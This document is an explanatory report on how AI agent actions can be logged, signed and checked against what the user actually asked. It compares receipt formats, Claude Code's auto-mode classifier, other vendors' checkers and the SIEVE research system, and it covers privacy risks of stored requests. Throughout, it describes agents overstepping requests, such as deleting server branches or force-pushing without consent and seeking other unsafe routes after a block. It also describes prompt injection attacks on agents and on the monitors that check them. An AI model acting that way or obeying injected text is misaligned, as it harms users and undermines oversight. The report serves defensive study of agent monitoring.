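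A program signs a record with a private key that only it should hold. Anyone with the matching public key can verify that the private key signed exactly these bytes. If someone changes "laptop" to "server" in the record, verification fails. The verifier has to reproduce the same bytes, but programs can write the same JSON with its fields in a different order, so receipt formats usually specify one standard way to write it out before signing.

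A signature on each record doesn't reveal that a whole record is missing. For this, each record includes a hash of the one before it. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any text into a short fixed-length value, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same value. Dana's case would give this chain:

| Record | Content | Hash of the previous record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "clean up old branches" | None |
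| 2 | "only the ones on my laptop" | Hash of record 1 |
| 3 | Deletion of `feature/search` on the server | Hash of record 2 |

If the administrator deletes record 2, record 3 still contains record 2's hash, which matches nothing left in the log. If the administrator replaces that hash with record 1's, the signature on record 3 no longer verifies.

An administrator who also holds the signing key can rewrite record 3 and sign it again, and the chain will still pass every test. Deleting record 3 also leaves a valid chain, because no later record refers to it. Regularly giving the latest hash to a third party, such as an auditor or a public log, addresses both problems because the outside copy can be used to show that the chain was altered.

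These measures protect only what was recorded. If the prompt hook crashed at 09:15, Dana's second message never entered the log, and the chain will still verify without it. A valid signature also doesn't mean that the call fits the request. The chain above is intact even though record 3 is a deletion forbidden in record 2.

### Formats for signed receipts

A receipt is a signed record of one agent action, often chained to the receipt before it. Agent Receipts (2026) is an open-source project that began in April 2026 and is still small. Its proxy sits in front of an MCP server and signs a receipt for every tool call. The receipt in its introductory example records the agent, the user, the type of action, the outcome and the position in the chain. The project warns against using its simplest setup in production, because the signing key is inside the agent's process, where anyone who can run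 code can forge receipts. It recommends keeping the key in a separate program.

The other formats in this comparison are Internet-Drafts. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the IETF, and it expires within six months. An individual's draft is a proposal and has no official status as a standard. Two of the drafts come from people at companies with products in this area.

*Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) describes the Acta format, which records whether a policy allowed or denied a tool call. *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* (xkumakichi, 2026) describes receipts that record whether a call succeeded and how long it took, so that other agents can decide whether to trust the tool. Nelson's Delegation Receipt, by contrast, is created before the action.

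| Format | Who signs | What it holds about the user's request | How receipts are linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Receipts | The proxy, or a separate signing program | The user's identifier | Sequence number and hash of the previous receipt |
| Acta | The component that applies the policy, typically a proxy | Nothing by default, though an optional session identifier can help to find it | Optional hash of the previous receipt |
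| XAIP | The agent, and optionally the caller | A hash of the tool's input | No link in the receipt |
| Delegation Receipt | The user | What the agent may and may not do, and when | A public log, and a pointer from each sub-receipt to its parent |

None of the first three formats includes the user's words by default, partly for privacy. Acta receipts leave out prompts deliberately. If a proxy signs its receipts but relies on an unsigned request log, someone could delete Dana's second message and every receipt for the agent's tool calls would still verify. To prevent this, the recorder can sign and chain the requests too, or the proxy can include a hash of the request record in each receipt.

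Acta can store such a reference in its optional `evidence` field, which lists what a decision was based on. The field's categories include consent and authorisation, and each entry can contain a hash of the supporting document. But Farley cautions that the signature on the receipt proves only that the signer made these claims. If a proxy writes "consent: satisfied" and signs it, an auditor has only the proxy's word. To count the entry as independent evidence, the auditor needs a second signature from someone the proxy operator doesn't control, and must have obtained that signer's key from a source other than the receipt.

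XAIP's optional second signature comes from the "caller", which in this format means whoever delegated the call, so it is not necessarily the user's approval. In the draft's example, a translation agent does the work and the caller is an orchestrator, probably another program. Before signing, the caller should at least confirm that it delegated this call, for instance by recomputing the hash of the input. xkumakichi notes that two valid signatures don't establish that both parties saw what happened, that the call was correct, or that the parties weren't colluding.

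### A scope the user signs beforehand

In Nelson's protocol, the user signs a statement of what the agent may do, and software publishes it to an append-only log before the agent starts. The agent then has to verify each action against it. The statement may not contain natural language in its scope, so "clean up old branches" has to become something like this, with made-up names for the branches:

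```json
{
  "scope": {
    "allowedActions": [
      { "operation": "delete", "resource": "git:local/feature/login-page" },
      { "operation": "delete", "resource": "git:local/feature/search" }
    ],
    "deniedActions": [
      { "operation": "delete", "resource": "git:origin/*" }
    ]
  }
}
```

The agent may do only what the list allows, and a denial overrides a permission. The full receipt also has a time window and a hash of the instructions the agent got from its operator, the company running it. If the operator changes those instructions after Dana signs, the hash no longer matches.

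The list settles in advance what the original request meant by "old", so a program can compare a call with it exactly. A main agent may also issue a sub-receipt to a subagent, but the sub-receipt can only narrow the parent's scope, so a subagent under this receipt couldn't gain permission to delete from the server.

The list is hard to produce. Few people would write it by hand, and Nelson acknowledges that users can't specify a scope accurately before they understand what the agent will do. The draft instead calls for a trial run in a sandbox without access to real resources. Software records everything the agent tries to use, generates a proposed scope from that record, and shows the user a plain-language summary to approve. In the branch case, an agent that misread the request would try to delete remote branches during the trial, and those branches would appear in the proposed scope. Dana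 would be protected only if she noticed them before signing.

A signed scope also doesn't replace the request. If Dana later complains that the list isn't what she asked for, an auditor needs her original words to judge the complaint. The receipt can include extra data under the same signature, so a host could add the turn identifier or a hash of her message.

### Payment mandates

Payments are a natural use for signed scopes, because the limits are easy to state and mistakes are expensive. Google's Agent Payments Protocol and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent both involve mandates that the user signs. The following simplified mandate illustrates the idea and doesn't use the format of either. Dana has asked her agent to "pay the plumber's invoice", and she signs this:

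```json
{
  "mandate_id": "m-2041",
  "user": "dana@example.com",
  "agent": "assistant-7",
  "request": "pay the plumber's invoice",
  "payee_account": "EXAMPLE-4471",
  "max_amount": "180.00",
  "currency": "GBP",
  "max_uses": 1,
  "expires": "2026-10-09T17:00:00Z",
  "signature": "..."
}
```

When the agent orders a payment, it sends the mandate along. The payment service verifies the signature with a public key that Dana registered earlier, checks that the mandate hasn't expired or been used, and compares the payment with the limits:

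| Payment the agent orders | Result |
|---|---|
| £165 to `EXAMPLE-4471` on Thursday | Allowed |
| £165 to another account, taken from a fraudulent invoice | Refused |
| £240 to `EXAMPLE-4471` | Refused |
| A second £165 to `EXAMPLE-4471` | Refused |
| £165 to `EXAMPLE-4471`, although the plumber hasn't finished the work | Allowed |

The last payment goes through because the mandate has no condition about the work. Any such condition would have had to be in the text Dana signed, in a form the payment service could check.

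The mandate's reliability also depends on where its details came from. If the agent had copied the account number from the fraudulent invoice before Dana signed, her signature would be genuine but the money would still go to the fraudster. The signing screen should therefore show the payee's name from a source other than the invoice, such as the bank's records or an earlier payment.

The service should keep the mandate's identifier with the payment, so that an auditor can trace the payment to the mandate and then to the request. Some privacy designs prevent this. Acta, for example, has a separate spending receipt that shows a purchase was within an approved budget but leaves out the agent, the organisation and the chain of delegation. The seller learns less about the buyer, but an auditor with only the receipt can't trace the purchase to the person who asked for it.

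## Comparing a tool call with the recorded request

Once a checker has linked a tool call to Dana's messages, it has to determine whether those messages cover the call. Developers have built such checkers in two main ways. Some give a language model the messages and the proposed call and ask it for a verdict. Others turn the request into rules or a plan before the agent starts, so that ordinary code can test each call against them. A model can handle wording that nobody anticipated, but its verdicts are hard to predict. Code gives the same answer every time, but it also enforces any mistakes made in translating the request.

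### A model that reads the request

In Claude Code's auto mode, a model approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic made this mode the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026. By 12 November, it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Many actions never reach the model. A proposed action goes through these steps:

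1. Claude Code applies the permission rules that the user or an administrator has set. It suspends any rule broad enough to allow arbitrary code, such as one that permits every Python command.
2. File reads, searches and edits inside the project directory go ahead without a check.
3. Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and calls to external tools, goes to a classifier. In its first stage, the classifier answers only yes or no, and its instructions tell it to err towards blocking.
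4. If the first stage flags the action, the classifier gets the same input again with an instruction to reason carefully. An action that passes this second stage goes ahead.
5. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. A session with no user present ends instead.

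Under step 2, if Dana writes "don't change the tests" and the agent edits a test file in the project, the classifier never receives that edit. Anthropic accepts this gap because users can review such edits in version control.

Claude Code gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but removes the agent's prose and tool results. The prose could persuade the classifier to allow an action, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved it earlier. Injected instructions enter the conversation through tool results, so a separate program scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious ones.

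Anthropic also tested a version that kept the prose and tool results, and it did worse on overeager actions. The company says this is because a shorter transcript is easier to read and contains less of the agent's framing. With the shorter transcript, however, the classifier can't trace where a value came from. If the agent cancels job `abc123` and the user never named that job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the ID in a list or made it up.

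Anthropic has since given the classifier some facts about the environment. According to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the classifier receives the repository's status before a command that could discard uncommitted work, and it checks whether the destination of a push is public. Anthropic made these changes after Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic examples. The classifier's miss rate on those attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent, so some of the earlier misses probably came from missing information.

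### How specific the request must be

Anthropic divides auto mode's blocking rules into hard and soft ones. Nothing the user writes can override a hard rule, such as the built-in one against sending private data outside. The user can override a soft rule with a message that "directly and specifically describes the exact action", so "force-push this branch" authorises a forced push but "clean up the repo" doesn't. The classifier reads the same `CLAUDE.md` files as the agent, so a standing instruction never to force-push applies to both.

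### How often auto mode is wrong

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions and published the results for the first stage alone and for both stages together:

| Test set | Error measured | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
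| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage reduces wrong blocks from about 850 to 40 per 10,000 calls, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. A user whose agent makes 200 calls in a session could expect roughly one wrong block, after which the agent usually only has to try again.

The 17 per cent figure is about 9 misses among 52 actions, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 9 to 30 per cent. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards, so it excludes any overeager action that nobody noticed.

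In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. One user had written "clean up the PR" (a pull request, a set of proposed changes to a project), and the classifier treated this as permission for a forced push. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one later. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

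The classifier had the user's exact words and still got the comparison wrong, so a more complete request log wouldn't have prevented these errors.

*Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests this step directly by keeping the action the same and changing only the permission. It uses 40 scenarios, each in four versions with different authorisation. The results suggest that accuracy depends heavily on the choice of model. In one group of 24 pairs, three models judged both members correctly for 4, 20 and 23 pairs respectively.

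### Auto mode compared with people

The usual alternative to auto mode is to ask the user before each action, but people are not very good at judging these requests. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a coding study, but not that it was measuring their response to that prompt.

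They blocked the command in 13.6 per cent of sessions. Auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The published totals give this breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more permission prompts, an effect called approval fatigue. In ordinary use, Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off.

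However, Anthropic ran the study on its own product and published it to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers worked in a test environment, where a careless approval couldn't damage anything of theirs, and people may be more careful with their own projects. The reported results also omit how many harmless commands each side blocked.

More importantly, the planted commands were so obviously dangerous that a checker could block them without comparing them with the request. But deleting an old branch from a server looks routine, so the checker has to notice that the user meant the local copies. The 89 per cent figure doesn't measure this ability, though the test on 52 overeager actions comes closer.

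Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model rated how harmful each action was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of auto mode sessions. This comparison takes the request into account, but users chose their own mode and may have had different kinds of work. The model that rated the actions could also misinterpret requests in the same ways as the classifier.

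### Checkers from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI

Three other large companies have checkers that compare an agent's actions with the request. Their inputs differ considerably from auto mode's:

| Checker | What it receives or considers | When it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Google Chrome's User Alignment Critic | The user's goal and metadata about the proposed action | Before each action that the agent proposes |
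| Microsoft's Task Adherence | Descriptions of the tools, and messages from the user, the agent and the tools | When a developer's program calls it, normally before a tool runs |
| OpenAI's Auto-review | The user's intent, the environment, the security policy and the likely impact | When the agent asks to do something outside its sandbox |

The User Alignment Critic is a separate model that can veto actions planned by Chrome's browsing agent. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, explains that the critic receives no unfiltered web content, so instructions on a malicious page can't reach it directly. After a veto, the agent gets feedback and can make a new plan or, after repeated failures, return control to the user. Chrome also asks the user before purchases, messages and other consequential steps. Berschadski (2026), in *Future Mode Part 2*, describes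 the critic as designed to veto an action "instantly" if an attack tries to hijack the agent, but neither Berschadski nor Parker gives an error rate for it.

Microsoft's *Task adherence* describes a service that developers can add to their own agents. The service returns true or false, with a reason if it finds a problem, and the developer decides whether to log the call, block it or ask a person. The developer also chooses what to send to the service. *Keeping Agents on Track*, a Microsoft blog post by katelynrothney (2025), gives an example request that contains only the user's message and the planned call, but the format also accepts the agent's replies and tool results. Including those gives the checker more context but also exposes it to the persuasion and injected text that Anthropic filters out. Microsoft's documentation gives no error rate.

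Auto-review is part of Codex, whose agent works in a sandbox that limits which files and network addresses it can reach. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the reviewer as a separate Codex agent that judges only requests to cross the sandbox boundary. An edit that violates the user's instructions but stays inside the sandbox therefore doesn't trigger a review, much like an edit inside the project directory in auto mode.

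OpenAI has reported that Auto-review approves about 99 per cent of the requests it receives. This figure doesn't measure how many of the approved actions users would have refused.

There is one published comparison of Auto-review and auto mode, but Anthropic commissioned it. Trajectory Labs, which ran it, tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each on every model. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 per cent succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

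The comparison is weaker evidence about the checkers than it seems. Even with permission checks off, attacks on the Claude models succeeded only 0.09 per cent of the time on average, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03 per cent of the time with full access, and that rate fell much further when Auto-review was on. OpenAI has also released a newer version since the test.

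### Turning the request into a plan

SIEVE, a research system by Liang, Hu and colleagues (2026), uses code for the tool calls that are easy to check and a model for the rest. Before the agent starts, a language model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions and writes an Intent Graph, which lists the expected tool calls, their order, and the source of each argument. The model hasn't received any emails or web pages at this point, so nothing in them can influence the graph.

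Suppose Dana writes "Pay Reed Plumbing £165" to an agent with two made-up tools, one that looks up a saved payee and one that sends money. The graph could contain:

| Step | Tool | Argument | Required source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `find_payee` | `name` | The request: "Reed Plumbing" |
| 2 | `send_money` | `account` | The `account` field in the result of step 1 |
| 2 | `send_money` | `amount` | The request: 165 |

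An arrow from step 1 to step 2 makes the payment wait for the lookup. When the agent proposes a call, code looks for a step that uses the same tool, is ready to run and hasn't run yet. It then compares the arguments:

| Proposed call | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Look up "Reed Plumbing" | Pass | Matches step 1 |
| Send £165 to the account from step 1 | Pass | Matches step 2 |
| Send £165 to an account from an email | Deviation | Wrong source, different account |
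| Send £240 to the account from step 1 | Deviation | Wrong amount |
| Send £165 a second time | Deviation | Step 2 has already run |

A call that passes runs at once. If Dana had written "pay the plumber's invoice", the amount would be somewhere in the text of an email, and the graph could only record which email it should come from. Code can't extract the right number from free text, so the outcome would be "unresolved". SIEVE sends deviations and unresolved calls to a second layer, which calculates a score:

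score = 0.1 × relevance + 0.7 × necessity + 0.1 × source reliability + 0.1 × (1 − risk)

Each part of the score is a number from 0 to 1. Relevance measures how similar the request is to the agent's justification for the call. A language model rates how necessary the call is for the task. Source reliability and risk come from fixed settings, at least in the published tests, and sending money has the maximum risk of 1. SIEVE blocks the call if the score is 0.5 or lower, approves it if the score is 0.8 or higher, and asks the user if the score is in between.

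For example, suppose the payment has a relevance of 0.8 and a source reliability of 0.5. Together these add 0.13 to the score, and the risk term adds nothing. If the model rates necessity at 0.5, the total is 0.48 and SIEVE blocks the payment. At 0.9, the total is 0.76 and Dana gets a question. At 1.0, the total is 0.83 and the payment goes through. The score is only a way to sort calls, and the authors caution against reading it as a probability that the action is safe.

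The second layer relies partly on the agent's justification, which Anthropic withholds from its classifier. The justification enters the relevance score directly, and the model that rates necessity can also receive it. The score is therefore vulnerable to injected instructions, as a proxy's `context` field is.

### How well SIEVE works

The authors tested SIEVE on AgentLure, a collection of tasks in which the agent has to work out what to do from material it reads, some of which an attacker has changed. The table gives their results for 320 attacks and for the same kinds of task without an attack:

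| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.1% | 100% |
| IPIGuard | 2.81% | 42.5% |
| DRIFT | 6.56% | 82.5% |
| ARGUS | 9.69% | 90.0% |
| SIEVE | 5.94% | 97.5% |

IPIGuard also plans the tool calls in advance, as a graph of which calls depend on which. It stopped the most attacks but kept the agent from completing more than half of the ordinary tasks, which suggests that the plans were too rigid for tasks whose details emerge during the work. DRIFT derives rules for the order of calls and for their data, then checks departures from those rules as the agent works. It was nearly as secure as SIEVE but completed fewer tasks. ARGUS traces a call's arguments back to passages in the material the agent has read.

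On AgentDojo, an older collection in which users usually state the operation they want, SIEVE reduced successful attacks from 11.99 to 0.34 per cent. Sending every call on AgentLure to the second layer gave the same completion rate as using code first, but required 3.6 model reviews per task instead of about 2. When an attacker model rewrote the injected text with full knowledge of the scoring rules, the attack success rate rose from 5.94 to 7.5 per cent, though the attacker had only one try per task.

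In all 19 successful attacks in the main AgentLure test, the user had told the agent to carry out instructions in an outside source, and the attacker had completely replaced those instructions. In one case, the user asked the agent to follow the action item in a calendar event called "Introductory Meeting". The attacker had replaced the action item with an instruction to share a budget file with an outsider. The request covered whatever the event contained, so comparing the tool call with the request couldn't reveal the attack. The checker would have needed proof of who wrote the event.

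These tests all involve attackers, so they don't measure how often SIEVE stops an agent that oversteps on its own. The planning model could also misread the request, just as an agent does. Suppose Dana writes "get the £165 payment to Reed Plumbing ready" and wants to send it herself. If the planning model includes `send_money` in the graph, every argument has a known value, and the payment passes without another model comparing it with her words.

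The branch case is somewhat safer. The agent retrieves the names of the old branches while it works, so the graph can't specify them in advance, and each deletion goes to the second layer. That layer has Dana's original request and can still reject the deletion.

### Limits of translating requests into rules

SIEVE's graph is fairly simple, and more expressive rules are harder to get right. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, cites a benchmark on translating ordinary language into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. Only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of the models' translations had the correct meaning. These figures come from one benchmark and don't apply directly to a short list of tool calls, but they are a good reason to show a user any complicated rules before enforcing them.

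A narrower policy requires translating less of the user's request into rules. For each task in Chrome, a program that can't read untrusted pages decides which websites are relevant, and the browser limits the agent to those. The full design separates sites the agent may only read from sites where it may also click and type. Parker writes that Google first released a simpler version with a single list. That list could keep an agent shopping for a T-shirt away from the user's bank, but could not stop it from buying the wrong shirt.

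An organisation's rules are better suited to translation than a user's request, because they change rarely and someone can test them before use. A request usually arrives once, in new words, and the agent has to start on it within seconds. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic, 2026) describes a system for in-car assistants that translates the manufacturer's policy once and reuses the result. One rule says that when the assistant turns on the air conditioning, it must close any window that is more than 20 per cent open. The system converts this rule into steps that read the window positions, compare each with 20 per cent, and make a call to close each window above that.

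### When the request doesn't settle the matter

Some requests neither permit nor forbid the proposed call. Microsoft gives the example of a user telling an assistant to "write an email to the client about the missed deadline". The assistant drafts the email and prepares to send it, but the user hasn't asked it to. Microsoft's checker flags the call as premature, and the user gets to review the draft.

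A checker needs a third verdict for such cases, and the choice between allowing, blocking and asking depends on what each mistake costs. Take the invented remote deletions again, where 180 of 220 were authorised and 40 were not. Suppose that an unauthorised deletion does 10 units of harm, a needless block does 1, and a question costs the user 0.2. The average cost per deletion is then:

| Policy | Calculation | Average cost |
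|---|---|---|
| Allow every deletion | 40/220 × 10 | 1.8 |
| Block every deletion | 180/220 × 1 | 0.8 |
| Ask, and the user always answers correctly | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Ask, and the user catches 13.6% of the unauthorised ones | 0.2 + 40/220 × 0.864 × 10 | 1.8 |

Asking the user is the best policy if users read the question. If they catch only 13.6 per cent of bad actions, as the testers in Anthropic's study did, asking is about as bad as allowing everything. That figure comes from routine permission prompts, and users would probably catch more if asked a specific question, but the calculation shows why a checker should ask rarely.

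It also helps if the agent asks the user to approve a plan instead of single steps. Anthropic found that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Part of the difference may be that plans need changes more often, but the higher rate suggests that people read them. In the branch case, the agent could list the twelve branches it wants to delete from the server and ask once before it starts.

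A question to the user should name the part that the request left open. "Should I also delete these branches from the shared server?" is easier to answer well than "Allow this command?" A "yes" covers only those twelve branches, not every remote deletion for the rest of the session. Auto mode's misses include cases where approval for one action was treated as approval for another.

If auto mode blocks an action the user wanted, Anthropic recommends that the user say so in the next message and let the agent try again. This clearer request authorises the action and is logged as evidence that the user authorised it.

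Code is little help in deciding when the assistant should ask the user a question. In the test of the in-car assistant by Bouchekir and colleagues, the system handled 7 of 10 tasks about missing capabilities correctly in all three attempts, but only 4 of 10 tasks with ambiguous requests. Code could verify that the assistant had asked a question and received a "yes", but a model had to judge whether the assistant should have asked, and it was sometimes wrong.

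Blocking a tool call without asking the user has its own risk, because the agent may look for another way to finish the task. Anthropic reports that Claude usually finds a safer one, but a review by Dantas and colleagues describes a study of transaction-handling agents that often did not. The study's checker blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is a single study, and the review gives most of its main claims the lowest certainty rating.

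### Learning from earlier corrections

A user who has corrected the agent before may expect it to remember. In *LiveAsset*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system that uses such corrections to learn what a user wants and checks later work against what it has learned.

Corrections are often hard to interpret on their own. The team examined 331 messages in which people corrected or clarified a coding agent's work, and in 135 of them the person pointed out a problem without stating the desired result. If Dana writes "why is the release branch gone?", the agent can't tell from her words alone what to do next time. LiveAsset therefore uses the result before the correction, the correction itself and the revised result. If the agent responded by restoring the branch, LiveAsset could infer that a clean-up should leave release branches alone.

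It stores an explanation of what the user expects and why, a list of requirements that a model can check, and any relevant facts the user gave. For a new task, it selects the stored expectations that seem relevant and gives them to the agent. Before the agent replies to the user, a model checks the work against those expectations and sends it back if something is missing.

When GPT-6 Luna repeated research and reporting tasks using LiveAsset, it met 92.5 per cent of the earlier requirements, weighted by importance. It met 80.1 per cent when given the complete earlier conversation and 21.8 per cent with no history. LiveAsset's advantage was much smaller on changed tasks. In one set of these, it scored 0.861, compared with 0.857 for the complete conversation and 0.815 for no history. The simulated users based their corrections on the benchmarks' own scoring criteria, so real users' corrections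 may be harder to learn from.

LiveAsset's check also runs after the tool calls have taken effect, so it can't prevent any harm they cause. This is fine for a report that the agent can rewrite, but it wouldn't stop the agent from deleting a branch. A proxy could apply the stored requirements before each call, but Liu and colleagues did not test this.

A learned expectation is also weaker evidence of permission than a request. If Dana once answered "yes, do the ones on the server too", a system might conclude that she generally wants remote branches deleted, even though she consented only for that task. As with project instruction files, a checker can use learned expectations to add limits, such as keeping release branches, but not to grant permissions.

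## Privacy risks and legal duties of stored requests

Checking a tool call against the user's request requires storing the request, which may contain information that the agent never passes to a tool. For example, Dana might tell her agent, "Move my Thursday meetings to Friday. I'm having a biopsy and I don't want my manager to know." The agent sends a calendar tool only the meetings' identifiers and new times, and the tool log contains only those details. The request log also contains her biopsy and her wish to keep it from her manager. If her employer runs the request log, her manager may be able to read it.

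### What people put in their requests

People often include sensitive details in their requests on purpose. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, a small 2026 study of students, found that participants tended to disclose sensitive information when they thought the chatbot needed it for the task. They were sometimes unsure what counted as sensitive. The taxonomy in *What should AI forget?* (2026) covers job searches, conflicts at work and confidential business, private facts about relatives and close friends, and feelings such as loneliness, guilt and shame. Few tools have an argument meant to hold any of this information.

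*Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) analysed the ChatGPT histories of 300 people in the United States, Germany, Italy, France and Spain. The participants requested their histories from OpenAI and donated them, so most of the messages probably date from before they knew of the study. A language model found personal data, as EU law defines it, in 22 per cent of turns (one user message and the reply to it) and 35 per cent of conversations. These rates are approximate, because the model's labels were right only 79 per cent of the time in a sample that people also labelled. Participants needed at least 100 conversations to take part, so they were fairly heavy users.

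Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, report a higher rate. They found personal information in 34.5 per cent of 1.24 million messages that ChatGPT users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan had donated. Their figure may be too high, because they told the model that sorted the messages to assume that a question was about the user unless the user clearly said otherwise. Under that rule, a student who asks about diabetes for an essay may count as having disclosed an illness. These are some of the kinds of information they found:

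| Kind of information | Share of the messages with personal information |
|---|---|
| Job and education | 25.1% |
| Lifestyle and habits | 18.7% |
| Mental state, personality and mood | 11.6% |
| Location and movements | 11.0% |
| Wealth and salary | 5.9% |
| Family life and relationships | 4.0% |
| Physical health | 3.9% |
| Religion | 3.0% |
| Account credentials | 1.9% |

The last row amounts to about 8,000 messages, so a log of requests is likely to contain some passwords.

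Health comes up more often when researchers count whole conversations. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) used the same pool of donors and found personal health information in 21.3 per cent of 179,057 conversations. Their broad definition includes diet, exercise and sleep. They rated 3.6 per cent as high or extreme privacy risks, for instance because of a stigmatised condition or a precise location.

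Zaman and Garimella cite a 2024 study by Mireshghallah and colleagues that had already found such disclosure to be widespread. The study also found that standard tools for detecting personal information missed much of the context.

All of these studies cover chatbot conversations, and people may write differently to an agent. The request "Clean up old branches" reveals almost nothing about Dana, but an agent that handles email, calendars and payments will probably receive requests much closer to those in the ChatGPT histories.

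### Who can read a stored request

The people most likely to read a stored request work for the organisation that stores it. An administrator who can search the log for a faulty deletion can usually also search it for a colleague's name. The log may contain personal questions, because some employees ask them from their work accounts.

If the organisation buys its logging from another company, that company's staff may also have access to the stored requests. The model provider already receives the user's words, and the logging vendor then holds a second copy under its own rules. Users can't assume that a company will use their words only to answer them. In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, Christakis (2026) found that major chatbot providers normally train models on users' conversations.

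Software can also spread a request's contents. ChatGPT's memory feature saves facts about the user for later conversations. Zaman and Hoque found that over 95 per cent of its entries came from messages in which the user hadn't explicitly asked it to remember anything. The feature also tended to record passing symptoms as lasting diagnoses. A log that stores a model's summary of each request could make the same mistake, and the summary would then be less accurate than the user's own words and more damaging to the user.

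Attackers are the other group, and one leak shows how much they can get from a single database. Chat & Ask AI is a mobile app that passes users' messages to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users' Private Conversations* reports that a security researcher called Harry found that Google Firebase, which stored the app's data, was misconfigured. Anyone could make themselves an "authenticated" user and read the stored files. Harry said he could reach 300 million messages from more than 25 million people, and he analysed a sample of a million messages. The files contained each user's complete chat history with timestamps and the name they had given the chatbot.

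Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026) describes leaked messages that reportedly included discussions of illegal activities and requests for help with suicide. The figures for the leak's size are the researchers' own counts, which differ. OECD's *AI Apps on Apple App Store Leak Data of Millions of Users* (2026), an incident database entry, has a machine-written summary that attributes a count of 406 million records from 18 million users to the security firm CovertLabs.

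The weakness was in the app's own storage, not at the companies whose models it used. Even if the model provider protects its own data well, a request recorder creates a similar risk because it adds another database of users' words.

### The court dispute over ChatGPT's logs

Courts can also order a company to keep conversations that it would otherwise have deleted and to give them to its opponents. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training models on its articles without permission. The case is now one of 16 copyright lawsuits grouped together in a federal court in New York.

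In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. This included chats that users had deleted, which OpenAI normally removes within 30 days. OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended in September 2025. According to OpenAI, the order didn't affect customers with a zero-retention agreement, since the company stored no conversations for them.

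The parties also argued about how many conversations OpenAI had to hand over. The news organisations asked for 120 million logs and accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million, according to *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026), an article for the law firm Jones Walker. In October 2025, OpenAI proposed to search the 20 million logs and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. Wang rejected this in November, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026.

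OpenAI had argued that the other conversations were irrelevant and that handing them over would needlessly invade users' privacy. The court held that even these conversations could help show whether ChatGPT competes with the plaintiffs' works, which matters to OpenAI's fair use defence. It accepted that users had "sincere" privacy interests but found them sufficiently protected by the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order limiting how the parties may use the material. Stein also distinguished the users from people whose phones had been tapped, because the users had voluntarily sent their messages to OpenAI.

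Removing identifying details may protect users less than the court assumed. Zaman and Garimella took conversations without names and other identifiers, removed every message that their filter had flagged as stating the user's demographics, and had a language model guess those demographics from the rest. The model's F1 scores were 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. It also made systematic errors, such as classifying about half of the women as men. The results show that conversations still reveal a lot about a person after such a clean-up, although guessing these traits isn't the same as finding a user's name.

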